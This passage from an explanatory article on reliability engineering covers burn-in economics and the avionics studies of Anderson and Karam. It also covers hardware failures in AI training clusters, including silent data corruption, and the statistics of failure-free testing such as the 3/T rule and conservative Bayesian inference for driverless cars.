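As before, f(t) is the rate at which units from the original batch fail at age t. The rule compares what one more hour of burn-in saves with what it loses. Units that would have failed in the customer's first hour, a fraction of about f(b) of the batch, now fail in the factory, and each saves C − c₀. But the customer's period also ends an hour later in each unit's life, so a fraction of about f(b + τ) that would just have lasted until the end now fails. Each of these units loses the gain K and incurs the cost C. Burn-in is worth continuing while the savings exceed the losses.

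A published example applies the rule to memory circuits. The costs give a threshold of 0.476, which would result, for instance, if a failure in burn-in cost 1, a failure in use cost 11 and a success earned 10. The ratio on the left reaches this threshold after 102.9 time units, so that is the best length of burn-in. After a burn-in of that length, units fail a little less than half as fast at the end of the customer's period as at the start.

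The rule can also be applied to the batch from the previous section, in which 2 percent of units are weak. If a factory failure costs $100, a failure in the first year costs $1,000 and a year of good service is worth $200, the threshold is 900/1,200, or 0.75. The ratio starts at about 0.005, because so many units fail early, and reaches 0.75 after about 645 hours. If the batch had no weak units, the ratio would be 0.99 from the start, and applying the rule would correctly result in no burn-in.

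This version of the rule leaves out the cost of the oven. If each hour costs five cents per unit, the best duration falls from 645 hours to about 130. Acceleration, however, reduces the oven time needed for the same effect. If heat makes weak units fail 78 times faster, the manufacturer can get the effect of 645 hours in a little over eight. In practice, the duration may depend less on the cost of a field failure than on the cost of oven time and on an activation energy that nobody has measured very well.

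### What too much burn-in costs

Heat speeds up both wear and the growth of defects, often by different factors. Suppose the early failures in a product have an activation energy of 0.3 eV, while the process that eventually wears it out has 1.0 eV. By the earlier table, 168 hours at 125 °C would expose six weeks' worth of early failures and use up nearly ten years of life. Raising the oven to 150 °C would make this worse, speeding up the defects by a further factor of 1.7 and the wear by a further 5.6. The manufacturer would do better with less heat and a different stress, such as voltage, if that stress speeds up the defects more than the wear.

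High stress can also create flaws. A harsh temperature cycle may start a crack in a good solder joint, and the product can then pass its final test and fail a year later. The Department of Defense allows a test to exceed a device's maximum ratings only if engineers have established that the test is non-destructive and have taken precautions against permanent degradation. Suhir warns that nobody knows how often burn-in damages healthy units, which suggests that it is difficult to establish that a test is non-destructive.

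Manufacturers also lose good units during the test. Suppose the 200 weak units in a batch of 10,000 have a mean life of 10,000 hours, instead of the 100 hours assumed so far, and heat speeds up every kind of failure by a factor of 78. A 168-hour burn-in then removes about 146 weak units and 127 strong ones. The chance that a delivered unit fails in its first year drops from 2.0 to 1.2 percent. Whether this reduction is worth losing 127 good units depends on the costs C and c₀.

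### Whether to burn in at all

Suhir's criterion is meant for deciding whether a batch needs burn-in at all, before anyone chooses a schedule. Under it, a batch whose failure rate starts out almost flat needs no burn-in. If the initial slope is steep, burn-in is needed but can be very short, because the worst units are so unreliable that even a brief, mild test will remove them.

This criterion might well lead an engineer to decide against burn-in for the batch with longer-lived weak units. At normal stress, the curve's initial slope is about 10,000 times shallower than in the original example. Yet the weak units more than double the failures in the first year, and an accelerated burn-in would remove most of them.

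The slope also depends on the stress at which the engineer measures it. If every failure happens 78 times sooner, the failure rate per test hour is 78 times higher and changes 78 times faster, so the slope becomes about 6,000 times steeper. A useful cut-off would therefore have to specify the test conditions and take the costs into account. Suhir leaves it to future work to determine which slopes are acceptable and to verify the criterion experimentally.

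## How well has burn-in worked in practice, from avionics to AI data centres?

Burn-in has kept many defective units from reaching customers. But burned-in equipment has also failed soon after delivery, often because the factory test left out a condition that occurred in use. *Environmental Burn-In Effectiveness* (Anderson, 1980) documents both results in unusual detail. McDonnell Aircraft, working for the US Air Force, studied six avionics systems (electronic equipment for aircraft) in the factory and followed the military ones into their first flights. The burn-ins consisted of temperature cycles, some with vibration, so many engineers would now call them environmental stress screening.

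### What avionics makers did in 1980

Anderson sent a questionnaire to 114 potential respondents, and 33 organisations answered. All of them had used temperature cycles, most often with a low of −55 °C and a high of 55 or 71 °C. The number of cycles varied much more, from one to 70, and Anderson could not explain the differences by the number of parts in the equipment.

Much of this seems to have been habit. When asked what shaped a new screen, 91 percent of respondents named experience with similar equipment and 67 percent named the customer's wishes. The temperatures came largely from MIL-STD-781B, a military standard for demonstrating reliability on a sample of equipment. If a manufacturer burned in the sample, the standard required the same burn-in for every production unit. Manufacturers wanted the sample to pass, so they burned in both the sample and the production units under the conditions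 of the test.

Thirty of 46 respondents thought the mild, single-frequency vibration in many of these screens was of little use for finding defects. Yet 21 of 31 vibrated their equipment during the temperature cycles, and all 21 used that kind. Manufacturers rarely changed a test once it was in a contract, unless the equipment was giving serious trouble in the field.

### How many defects did the burn-ins remove?

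Anderson recorded the cycle in which each unit first failed. One product was the display unit of a fighter's head-up display, which projects flight information onto glass in front of the pilot. In the first cycle, 29 of 198 units (15 percent) failed. In the second, 10 of the remaining 169 (6 percent) failed, and after a few cycles the failure rate was roughly level.

To estimate how many units had latent defects, Anderson fitted this failure rate to the data:

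h(t) = c + m·r·e^(−rt).

Here c is the rate of chance failures, m is the average number of latent defects in a new unit, and r is the rate at which a defect turns into a failure. If defects occur independently, the chance that a new unit has none is e^(−m), so the share of units with at least one is 1 − e^(−m). For units that have run for t hours without failing, the average number of defects is down to m·e^(−rt), and the defective share is

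1 − exp(−m·e^(−rt)).

For the display unit, m was 0.12 and r was 0.39 per hour, and each cycle included four hours with the power on. So 11 percent of units were defective before the test, and about 2.5 percent of those that survived the first cycle were still defective.

The table gives Anderson's estimates for units that passed their first burn-in without a failure.

| Unit | Parts | Cycles | Defective before | Defective after |
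|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter: head-up display unit | 965 | 12 | 11% | under 1% |
| Fighter: head-up display processor | 931 | 12 | 14% | under 1% |
| Fighter: inertial measurement unit | 3,125 | 3 | 31% | under 1% |
| Fighter: navigation control panel | 472 | 3 | 13% | under 1% |
| Fighter: roll and yaw computer | 1,246 | 9 | 9% | under 1% |
| Fighter: pitch computer | 994 | 9 | 5% | under 1% |
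| Airliner: inertial navigation unit | 4,537 | 3 | 59% | 19% |
| Airliner: pitch computer | 4,872 | 16 | 71% | 36% |
| Airliner: roll computer | 3,894 | 16 | 59% | 23% |
| Airliner: yaw computer | 2,682 | 16 | 46% | 15% |
| Airliner: air data computer | 1,600 | 21 | 28% | under 1% |

The airliner equipment looks much worse, partly because it has more parts. Its defect figures may also be too high. In four of its five units, the failure rate had not levelled off by the end of the test, so the model could not estimate the rate of chance failures. It set that rate to zero and counted every failure as a defect.

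For the military equipment, the later cycles exposed very few defects. The display processor's manufacturer ran 12 cycles, though four, with the last three failure-free, would have been enough to reduce the share of defective units to 1 percent. Anderson concluded that makers of military systems could cut the number of cycles by up to two-thirds without shipping more defective units. The study recommended starting with ten cycles for new equipment and usually keeping at least four for mature products.

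Anderson found no sign that burn-in was wearing the equipment out. The air data computer's failure rate seemed to rise in the last 25 hours of its test, but neither Anderson nor the manufacturer could find a cause, and Anderson treated the rise as chance. A test of about 200 hours would reveal only very fast wear.

### Repairs that introduced new defects

Repaired units were often still defective when they went back into the test. In the second of the inertial measurement unit's three burn-ins, about 6 percent of the units were defective at the start, but 22 percent of those that failed were defective after repair. Technicians usually replaced a whole circuit card, and the new card might never have been through burn-in. Sometimes they replaced the wrong card or bent a connector pin.

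Several manufacturers let a repaired unit resume at the cycle in which it had failed, or at the next one. A unit that failed in its last cycle could ship with almost no testing of the repair. Anderson therefore wanted every repaired unit to complete several cycles in a row without failing.

### Which defects did temperature cycling find?

Temperature cycling mostly found bad parts, especially integrated circuits. The failure rate from poor workmanship was lower and changed little during the tests. Design faults hardly appeared, probably because the manufacturers had already made more than 200 of each product and corrected most of these faults.

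The inertial measurement units went through random vibration between two of their burn-ins, and 26 of 224 failed. Of the failures that engineers could classify, 42 percent came from parts, 21 percent came from workmanship, and the rest could not be reproduced. In the first temperature-cycling test, parts had caused about 80 percent of the classifiable failures. Vibration and temperature cycling were clearly finding different flaws, so doing more of one would not have replaced the other.

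### Did longer burn-in make equipment more reliable?

The study had no comparison group that skipped burn-in, so Anderson could not directly measure how many field failures burn-in prevented. *Burn-In: Which Environmental Stress Screens Should Be Used* (Karam, 1981), a literature survey for the Air Force, describes a case that comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. The AN/ASW-25 was a data link that helped Navy aircraft land on carriers. Its contract required an average of at least 1,000 hours between failures, but early units averaged 259.

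The manufacturer changed some parts and lengthened a run at room conditions from 24 to 75 hours, which raised the average only to 327 hours. It then added 12 temperature cycles, and the average rose to 1,200 hours. In the first tests with 32 cycles, the average was more than 1,700 hours.

These numbers probably overstate what customers gained. The manufacturer measured reliability under the same standard test conditions it used for the added cycles, so units with defects those conditions could expose had already had a chance to fail. Karam does not give the failure rate on aircraft carriers.

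The length of a test can also be misleading. The AN/ARC-164, an airborne radio, had to complete 48 hours of temperature cycling without a failure, but later testing showed an average of 250 hours between failures against a requirement of 1,000. The test chambers were already full, so engineers cut a two-hour stay at high temperature from each six-hour cycle to fit more cycles into the same time. According to Karam, the shorter cycles were about as good at finding defects.

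### Why did burned-in equipment fail on the aircraft?

Anderson estimated that under 1 percent of the head-up display units that survived the 12-cycle burn-in were defective. Yet about a fifth of the units that completed it without a failure failed the acceptance test that followed. The airliner's pitch computer did even worse. Only 33 of the 86 computers completed burn-in without a failure, and 30 of those 33 then failed their acceptance test.

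The acceptance tests were more thorough than the checks during burn-in. A display unit's burn-in relied on the unit's built-in self-test, and technicians checked the airliner computers only once every four cycles, so a unit could fail in the chamber without anyone noticing. If it failed only when hot or cold, it could then pass the acceptance test, which took place at room temperature.

Technicians at the aircraft factory found more defects, rejecting 9 percent of display units, 7 percent of display processors and 12 percent of inertial measurement units at installation. Some of the reasons were trivial, such as a missing screw or nameplate, and some units may have been damaged on the way. But Anderson estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the units that passed had defects that would show up in flight. Altogether, about one in six of each product was defective when it reached the factory.

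The failure rate of nearly all the military units fell over their first few flights. Where Anderson had comparable burn-in data, the rate had already levelled off in the factory, so more of the same burn-in cycles would not have found the defects that appeared in flight. Finding them required other stresses or better electrical checks. About four flights before delivery removed most of them, though an estimated 7 percent of accelerometer assemblies still had a defect. Spare units went straight from the supplier to the user without any flights, and were less reliable as a result.

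The flights were also a fairly good guide to later service, because they resembled it. Based on the flights, the display unit was expected to average 227 flight hours between failures, and service records showed an average of 220. The roll and yaw computer, however, was expected to average 370 hours, and the records showed 773.

In 2015, NASA auditors found that a manufacturer of military-grade chips had made a more basic mistake by leaving a chip disabled throughout its static burn-in, so it drew no current. They recommended that specifications for new parts explicitly require the parts to stay enabled during burn-in. They also found parts rated for 200 MHz going through burn-in at 6 MHz, so the circuits switched at 3% of the rate possible in use and generated less internal heat. Records of the oven temperature and the number of hours would not have revealed either problem.

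Burn-in tests only the components it exercises, so NASA tells engineers working on small satellites to choose power loads, switch positions and data flows that involve every component. NASA also considers burn-in at room temperature very unlikely to find defects and probably not worth the cost.

### How common is the bathtub curve?

Many products don't follow the bathtub curve, which is the starting point of the usual argument for burn-in. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a United Airlines report to the US Department of Defense, Nowlan and Heap (1978) sorted airline equipment into six patterns by how the failure rate changed with age. Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* gives the share of equipment in each pattern.

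| How the failure rate changes with age | Share | High when new? |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, stays level, then rises (bathtub) | 4% | Yes |
| Stays level, then rises | 2% | No |
| Rises gradually | 5% | No |
| Starts low, then rises quickly to a level | 7% | No |
| Stays level throughout | 14% | No |
| Falls, then stays level | 68% | Yes |

Accendo Reliability calls these figures shares of failures, but Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns* describes them as shares of the items that Nowlan and Heap studied. A type of pump that failed 100 times would count 100 times in a share of failures but once in a share of items.

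These figures are evidence mainly against the right-hand end of the bathtub curve, because 89 percent of the items had no wear-out period. That is a good argument against replacing parts at a fixed age. The figures fit the left-hand end much better, since 72 percent of the items had a high failure rate when new. Even so, people often cite them as evidence against the curve as a whole. Zabawski (2018), in *Failure probability curves*, complains that almost every presentation on the subject discusses the curve, while few say how rare it is.

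Burn-in would not necessarily have helped all 72 percent of the items. Anderson's repaired units also had a high failure rate at first, and airline equipment goes in and out of workshops throughout its life, so some of the early failures in the airline data may have come from maintenance. Burn-in at the original factory can't prevent those failures. For the other 28 percent of items, the data give no reason to burn in.

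Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman also questioned how generally the curve applies, in *A Critical Look at the Bathtub Curve* (2003). One theoretical difficulty is that a batch can have many weak units without a high failure rate at the very start. Suppose 2 percent of units are weak and their lives follow a Weibull distribution with a shape of 2 and a scale of 100 hours, while the strong units almost never fail. A weak unit's failure rate starts at zero and rises as its flaw grows, so the batch's failure rate starts near zero, peaks at about 70 hours and then falls.

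In this batch, a 24-hour burn-in would catch only about 6 percent of the weak units, but 168 hours would catch about 94 percent. An engineer who stopped after a day would see very few failures and might conclude that the batch had no weak units. Suhir's slope criterion would also give the wrong answer.

### Why did some manufacturers cut back on burn-in?

As manufacturing improves, burn-in finds fewer defects for the same money. If burn-in costs $50 a unit and 2 percent of units are defective, the manufacturer pays at least $2,500 for each defect it finds. If only 0.02 percent are defective, it pays at least $250,000. Few products justify spending that much to find one defect, although a satellite may.

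Some of the companies in Anderson's survey were already adjusting their tests for this reason. Three had reduced the number of cycles, mostly because few units were failing. Eight had increased it, several after poor results in the field. One respondent wanted more screening at the start of production and less once the product was mature.

Military guidance later included a similar step. Caroli and Woo (1994), in *Environmental Stress Screening Process Improvement Study*, combined five guidebooks into one procedure, which includes deciding when to switch from screening every unit to testing only samples. Once corrective action has nearly eliminated the need for screening, the manufacturer can run a separate test for some confidence that the product will still be reliable in the field.

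Anderson saw a risk in treating a low failure rate as a reason to drop burn-in. Suppliers may be taking more care because burn-in failures cost them money. If the buyer removes the test, the share of defective units could rise again, and a buyer who relied on the earlier rate would learn of the rise only through field failures.

### GPU clusters

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Before a new cluster goes into use, its operator typically runs the GPUs at full load, checks the memory for errors and measures how fast the servers exchange data. Many operators also run a trial training job, which uses the GPUs, memory and network together. The industry often calls this process burn-in, although it also finds loose cables and wrong settings.

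These tests matter because the GPUs in a training run usually have to work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. GPU problems, including faulty memory, caused 58.7 percent of them.

Individual GPUs rarely failed. If all 16,384 ran throughout, the cluster accumulated about 21 million GPU-hours, with one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six years of continuous use for one GPU. A user with a single GPU might never see such a failure, but a cluster of this size has several every day. Even a perfect burn-in would not prevent chance failures in good GPUs, and at this scale those alone can stop a job many times a week. Meta's engineers instead relied on saving progress often and restarting quickly, and the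 run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

Some servers keep causing jobs to fail even though routine health checks don't single them out. Kokolis, Kuchnik, Hoffman and colleagues looked for these "lemon nodes" in 11 months of work on two Meta research clusters (*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, 2025). Removing these servers reduced the failure rate of large jobs from 14 to 4 percent. The operator could identify them only from their record in service, much as the defects in Anderson's units appeared in flight.

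Microsoft's *SuperBench* (2024) describes a related problem in the company's cloud data centres. Spare components can hide a fault, so a server keeps working but gradually slows down. Microsoft therefore keeps testing servers throughout their lives, using benchmarks that resemble real AI work. In simulations, choosing well when to test and what to run increased the average time between incidents by up to 22.6 times. That figure is the best simulated result, not a measure of the improvement customers saw.

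Operators also can't assume that a new generation of GPUs will fail the same way as the last one. In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), Cui, Patke and colleagues analysed 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, a research computer with two generations of Nvidia GPUs. The newer H100s had memory errors about 3.2 times as often per GPU as the older A100s, but several of their other critical parts were more reliable. An acceptance test designed around the A100's faults could easily spend too little time on the H100's memory.

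### Silent data corruption

Most of the failures described so far stop the equipment or raise an alarm. In silent data corruption, a chip gives a wrong result without any error signal, and the program continues to use it. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) describes a case from Meta's data centres. When one processor core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, it gave 0 instead of 156. The software was using the calculation to find the size of a file, so it treated the file as empty and the data went missing. The same core gave the right answer for 1.1 to the power of 52.

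A factory test can miss a processor core that gives wrong results, because the fault may appear only with a certain instruction, certain numbers and a certain temperature, and the manufacturer can't try every combination. In *Cores That Don't Count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues estimated that Google had a few such cores per several thousand machines. Some began to give wrong results only after a period of normal service.

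*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang et al., 2023) reports how well tests before service caught these faults in more than a million processors at Alibaba. Testing before and during service found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000. About 90 percent of these were caught before they entered production. Regular tests afterwards found the other 10 percent, or about 35 per million processors. The true number of faulty processors may be higher, because the study counted only faults that its tests could find.

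In AI training, a small error can spread because each step starts from the results of the last one. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma and colleagues ran the same training on healthy servers and on servers that a cloud operator had withdrawn for giving wrong results, then compared the calculations. Most of the errors were small, but they could still lead to a model with different internal values, and some caused sudden jumps in the training error. A normal-looking training curve is therefore weak evidence that all the hardware is working correctly.

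Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions in its Llama 3 run to silent data corruption. Google tested for it continually while training Gemini 2.5, according to the model's 2025 technical report. When a step looked suspicious, the system repeated it and compared the results. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and about 6 percent of those repeats confirmed a hardware error, or roughly one or two errors per 10,000 steps. Most of the alarms were false, but repeating a step uses little computing time compared with days of training on corrupted results.

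Unlike a burn-in, these checks keep testing the chip at the temperatures it runs at and on the calculations it performs in use, and can catch faults that develop after it leaves the factory.

### Intel's unstable processors

Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors, launched in 2022 and 2023, are an example of damage that developed in use. By 2024 many owners were reporting crashes on computers that had worked well at first. In September 2024 Intel traced the instability to a circuit that distributes the clock signal inside each core. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit, which shifted the timing of the signal and raised the minimum voltage at which the processor worked reliably.

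Part of the cause was microcode, the low-level instructions built into the processor, which could request too much voltage even when the computer was nearly idle. Intel extended the warranty by two years and released several updates to prevent this, but the updates couldn't repair processors that had already aged.

A normal burn-in had little chance of preventing this. The problem came from the design and the microcode rather than from a few badly made units. A new processor could pass every test because the damage had not happened yet, and a longer burn-in at the same high voltages would have aged good processors before customers bought them. Intel had a better chance of finding the problem with a life test on a sample of processors, if they ran the real microcode and the test included the long idle periods of an ordinary desktop computer.

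## What does a test without failures prove?

A test in which nothing fails puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is constant, engineers who see no failures in T hours can claim with 95 percent confidence that it is below about 3/T per hour. They can't claim that it is zero, because a system with a low failure rate would probably have survived the test too.

By this measure, surviving a burn-in is weak evidence of reliability. If one computer runs for 168 hours without failing, the limit is about 0.018 failures per hour, which corresponds to a mean life of only 56 hours. The engineer with the spacecraft computer got a much better estimate from the same 168 hours, but only because the engineer was already 98 percent sure that the computer was strong before the test.

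### Where the 3 comes from

To find the 95 percent limit, engineers look for the constant rate λ at which the chance of surviving T hours, e^(−λT), is only 5 percent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

Some systems work in separate trials instead of continuous hours, such as a valve that opens on demand. If each of n independent trials has the same chance p of failing, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives

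p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A valve that opens 300 times without sticking therefore supports a claim that it sticks less than 1 percent of the time.

When the failure rate is constant, test hours on different units can be added together, so ten units running for 100 hours each count the same as one unit running for 1,000 hours. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to trade the number of vehicles in a road test against its length.

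### What 95 percent confidence means

A 95 percent confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. People easily misread it as the probability that the system is good.

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 designs. Ten of them practically never fail, and the other 990 have a failure rate just above the limit. About 50 of the bad designs pass by luck, along with the ten good ones, so five out of six designs that pass "with 95 percent confidence" are bad. If most of the 1,000 designs had been good, nearly all that passed would be good, but the confidence level would be the same.

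Good designs can also fail the test. A design with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22 percent chance of finishing without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 percent chance. Zheng and colleagues call the chance of passing an inadequate product the consumer's risk and the chance of failing an adequate one the producer's risk. The 3/T rule limits only the consumer's risk.

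If a failure occurs, engineers shouldn't start over and report only the next clean run. A design whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. Engineers should instead count the failure, which raises the limit from 3/T to about 4.7/T.

### From 1,000 hours to 3 billion

If a server runs for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, without a failure, the limit is 0.003 failures per hour. The test therefore hasn't ruled out a mean time between failures of 334 hours, or two weeks. At that rate the server would fail about 26 times in a year of continuous use, which may be good enough for a machine that somebody can restart.

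Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a far stricter limit for civil transport planes of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They considered this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the 3/T rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure. This would take about 340,000 years running one system, or 34 years running 10,000 copies at once.

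In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Seeing one failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought test budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

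They found an exception for systems that receive inputs very rarely. If a system gets one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, they can run 10 billion hours' worth of inputs in 16 days. This doesn't help with a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

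The distance depends on how much confidence people want. According to Kalra and Paddock, the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent for vehicle components.

| Confidence | Limit after T failure-free miles | Miles needed for 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69/T | 64 million |
| 90% | 2.3/T | 211 million |
| 95% | 3.0/T | 275 million |
| 99% | 4.6/T | 422 million |

The blog Driverless Future objects that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, which gives 291 million miles. Counting crashes fits the mathematics better, because two deaths in the same crash aren't independent events, but it hardly changes the conclusion.

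Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes more driving than showing that they are as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars really were 20 percent safer, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at 95 percent confidence. More common events take much less driving to test. The cars could be shown to match the human rate of reported injuries with 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the same fleet could cover in two months.

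### An even chance of lasting as long again

The 3/T rule gives a pessimistic limit, but a user may want to know how long the system will probably keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered this question for an observer who knows only that the system has run for T hours without failing.

They represented ignorance by treating every failure rate as equally plausible before the test. After T hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives each rate λ a weight of T·e^(−λT), so high rates become much less plausible than low ones. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over all the rates with these weights gives

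chance of surviving t more hours = T/(T + t).

A system that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running for the same time again without a failure. After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 91 percent chance of running for another 100, and only about a 10 percent chance of running for another year. An even chance of a billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of failure-free operation first.

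The result is nearly the same for the sticking valve from earlier. After 98 good openings, the chance that the next 98 all succeed is only about 50 percent.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their starting assumption was "rather unrealistic". It gives as much weight to a system that fails a thousand times an hour as to one that fails once a century, and few engineers would test a system they expected to fail that often. So they also calculated how confident an observer with more realistic prior beliefs would have to be before the test. In one of their examples, the target is a 50 percent chance that the system will last a million hours, and the test lasts only 1,000. To reach that target after a test without failures, the observer has to start with a 45.8 percent chance, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

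### Using earlier evidence to shorten the test

Zhao and colleagues agree that prior confidence matters this much, and think assessors should therefore state it openly and use it. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than this goal." Many sets of detailed beliefs fit that statement. The method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion, so that the assessor doesn't introduce unjustified optimism.

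Let q be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at or below the goal g. Let r be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. If the test has no failures, the least favourable case is that a good system only just meets the goal, with a rate of exactly g, while a bad one is only just bad enough to matter, with a rate of r. These two are the hardest to tell apart. After n miles without a failure, the confidence c that the rate is low enough is then

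c = q·e^(−gn) / [q·e^(−gn) + (1 − q)·e^(−rn)].

Solving for the number of miles gives

n = ln[(c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − q)/q)] / (r − g).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem, setting r to the human death rate and g to a hundredth of it. The table gives their results for prior confidence of 10 and 90 percent, along with two more calculated from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe |
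|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

With 90 percent prior confidence, the cars need to drive a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, because the test only has to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. With less than about 49 percent prior confidence, the conservative method requires more driving than Kalra and Paddock's.

So before the cars go on public roads, the assessor has to be 90 percent sure that they are a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this confidence could come from a separate safety system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, that is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The assessor would find out what share of similar systems that had passed similar checks proved free of dangerous faults after long use, then lower that figure a little out of caution.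 Simulation without failures could add to the assessor's confidence.

That kind of record is hard to build up. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded on every project so far. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the method, the calculation is the same as for the sticking valve. Ten successes in ten projects give a 92 percent chance that the next project will succeed. This assumes that the new project is as similar to the old ones as they were to each other. They doubted that most claims for software methods had even that much evidence behind them.

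A single death during the test also eliminates the saving. The same method then requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, compared with about 435 million for the ordinary calculation. This happens because the assessor said only that a good car would meet the goal or do better. After a death, the least favourable reading of that statement is that a good car would be almost perfect, which makes the death strong evidence that this car isn't a good one.

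For less demanding targets, the method can save time on tests that are short enough for companies to run. Zhao and colleagues give the example of farm or industrial vehicles, which may have a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the vehicles are ten times better than this limit needs under 1,000 failure-free miles, while the ordinary calculation requires about 3,000.

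### What can make the limit wrong?

The 5 percent in a confidence statement covers the chance of a lucky test, but not the chance that the calculation used the wrong assumptions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, therefore treat doubts about assumptions as a separate reduction in confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to account for doubt about a test's assumptions, which is to suppose that the system fails if any of them is false. An engineer who is 95 percent sure that a system is good enough if the assumptions hold, and 90 percent sure that they hold, would then be about 86 percent sure that the system is good enough. More testing of the same kind could not raise that figure above 90 percent.

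The 3/T rule assumes that test conditions occur in the same proportions as in use. Suppose a delivery robot fails only at night. Its customers run it at night 40 percent of the time, but only 100 of its 1,000 test hours are at night. The limit for the night hours alone is 0.03 failures per hour, so the limit for customers is 0.012, four times the 0.003 that the rule gives for all 1,000 hours. The calculation gives no limit for a situation that was missing from the test.

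Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a car would need before moving to a second city. In their example, the car has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death, just enough for the claim at 90 percent prior confidence. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if 80 percent sure, about 170 million, which is more than twice the original test.

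The same figures apply to a new version of the car in the same city, because the calculation also assumes the system doesn't change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce a worse one. After an update, the earlier miles may therefore no longer be valid evidence of the car's reliability, unless engineers have good reason to believe the update made nothing worse.

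The trials also have to be independent. Suppose engineers run a program 10,000 times by repeating each of 100 inputs 100 times. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input, they have done only 100 trials, and the limit on the chance of failure is 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. Milder dependence is harder to spot, as when a car drives the same route every day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to such cases. In its driverless-car examples, consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

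Finally, the limit of 3/T assumes that the engineers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/T, and if they catch a tenth, it rises to 30/T. This is a serious problem for software whose wrong answers look like right ones. Butler and Finelli warned that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it, which makes an already impractical test even longer.

The calculation can go wrong in many ways, but a co-author of the study by Zhao and colleagues defended it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety. The co-author concedes that the assumption that nothing changes is normally wrong, but argues that if a company's claim would need more evidence than the company has even under ideal assumptions, the claim is certainly too strong. This seems right, and it makes the 3/T rule more useful for rejecting claims than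 for accepting them.

### Why 1,000 units running for a week reveal nothing about year five

Adding up hours from different units assumes that the failure rate is constant. If 1,000 pumps run for a week without a failure, they accumulate 168,000 hours, or about 19 years. The 3/T rule then gives an upper limit of 18 failures per million hours. The test provides no evidence about 19-year-old pumps, because no pump ran for more than a week.

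Suppose every pump has a seal that wears out, and the seals' lives follow a Weibull distribution with a shape of 5 and a scale of five years. About 63 percent of the pumps will fail within five years, but the chance that any of the 1,000 fails in the first week is less than one in a billion. Pumps with seals that never wore out would pass just as surely, so the result can't help the manufacturer tell which kind it has.

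Butler and Finelli note that engineers can still calculate a limit for a Weibull distribution if they know its shape. For n units that all survive for a time t, the smallest scale that the test supports at 95 percent confidence is about

η = t·(n/3)^(1/β).

For 1,000 pumps tested for one week, with a shape parameter of 5, this is only 3.2 weeks. Doubling the length of the test doubles the result, but adding pumps hardly helps because the formula takes the fifth root of their number.

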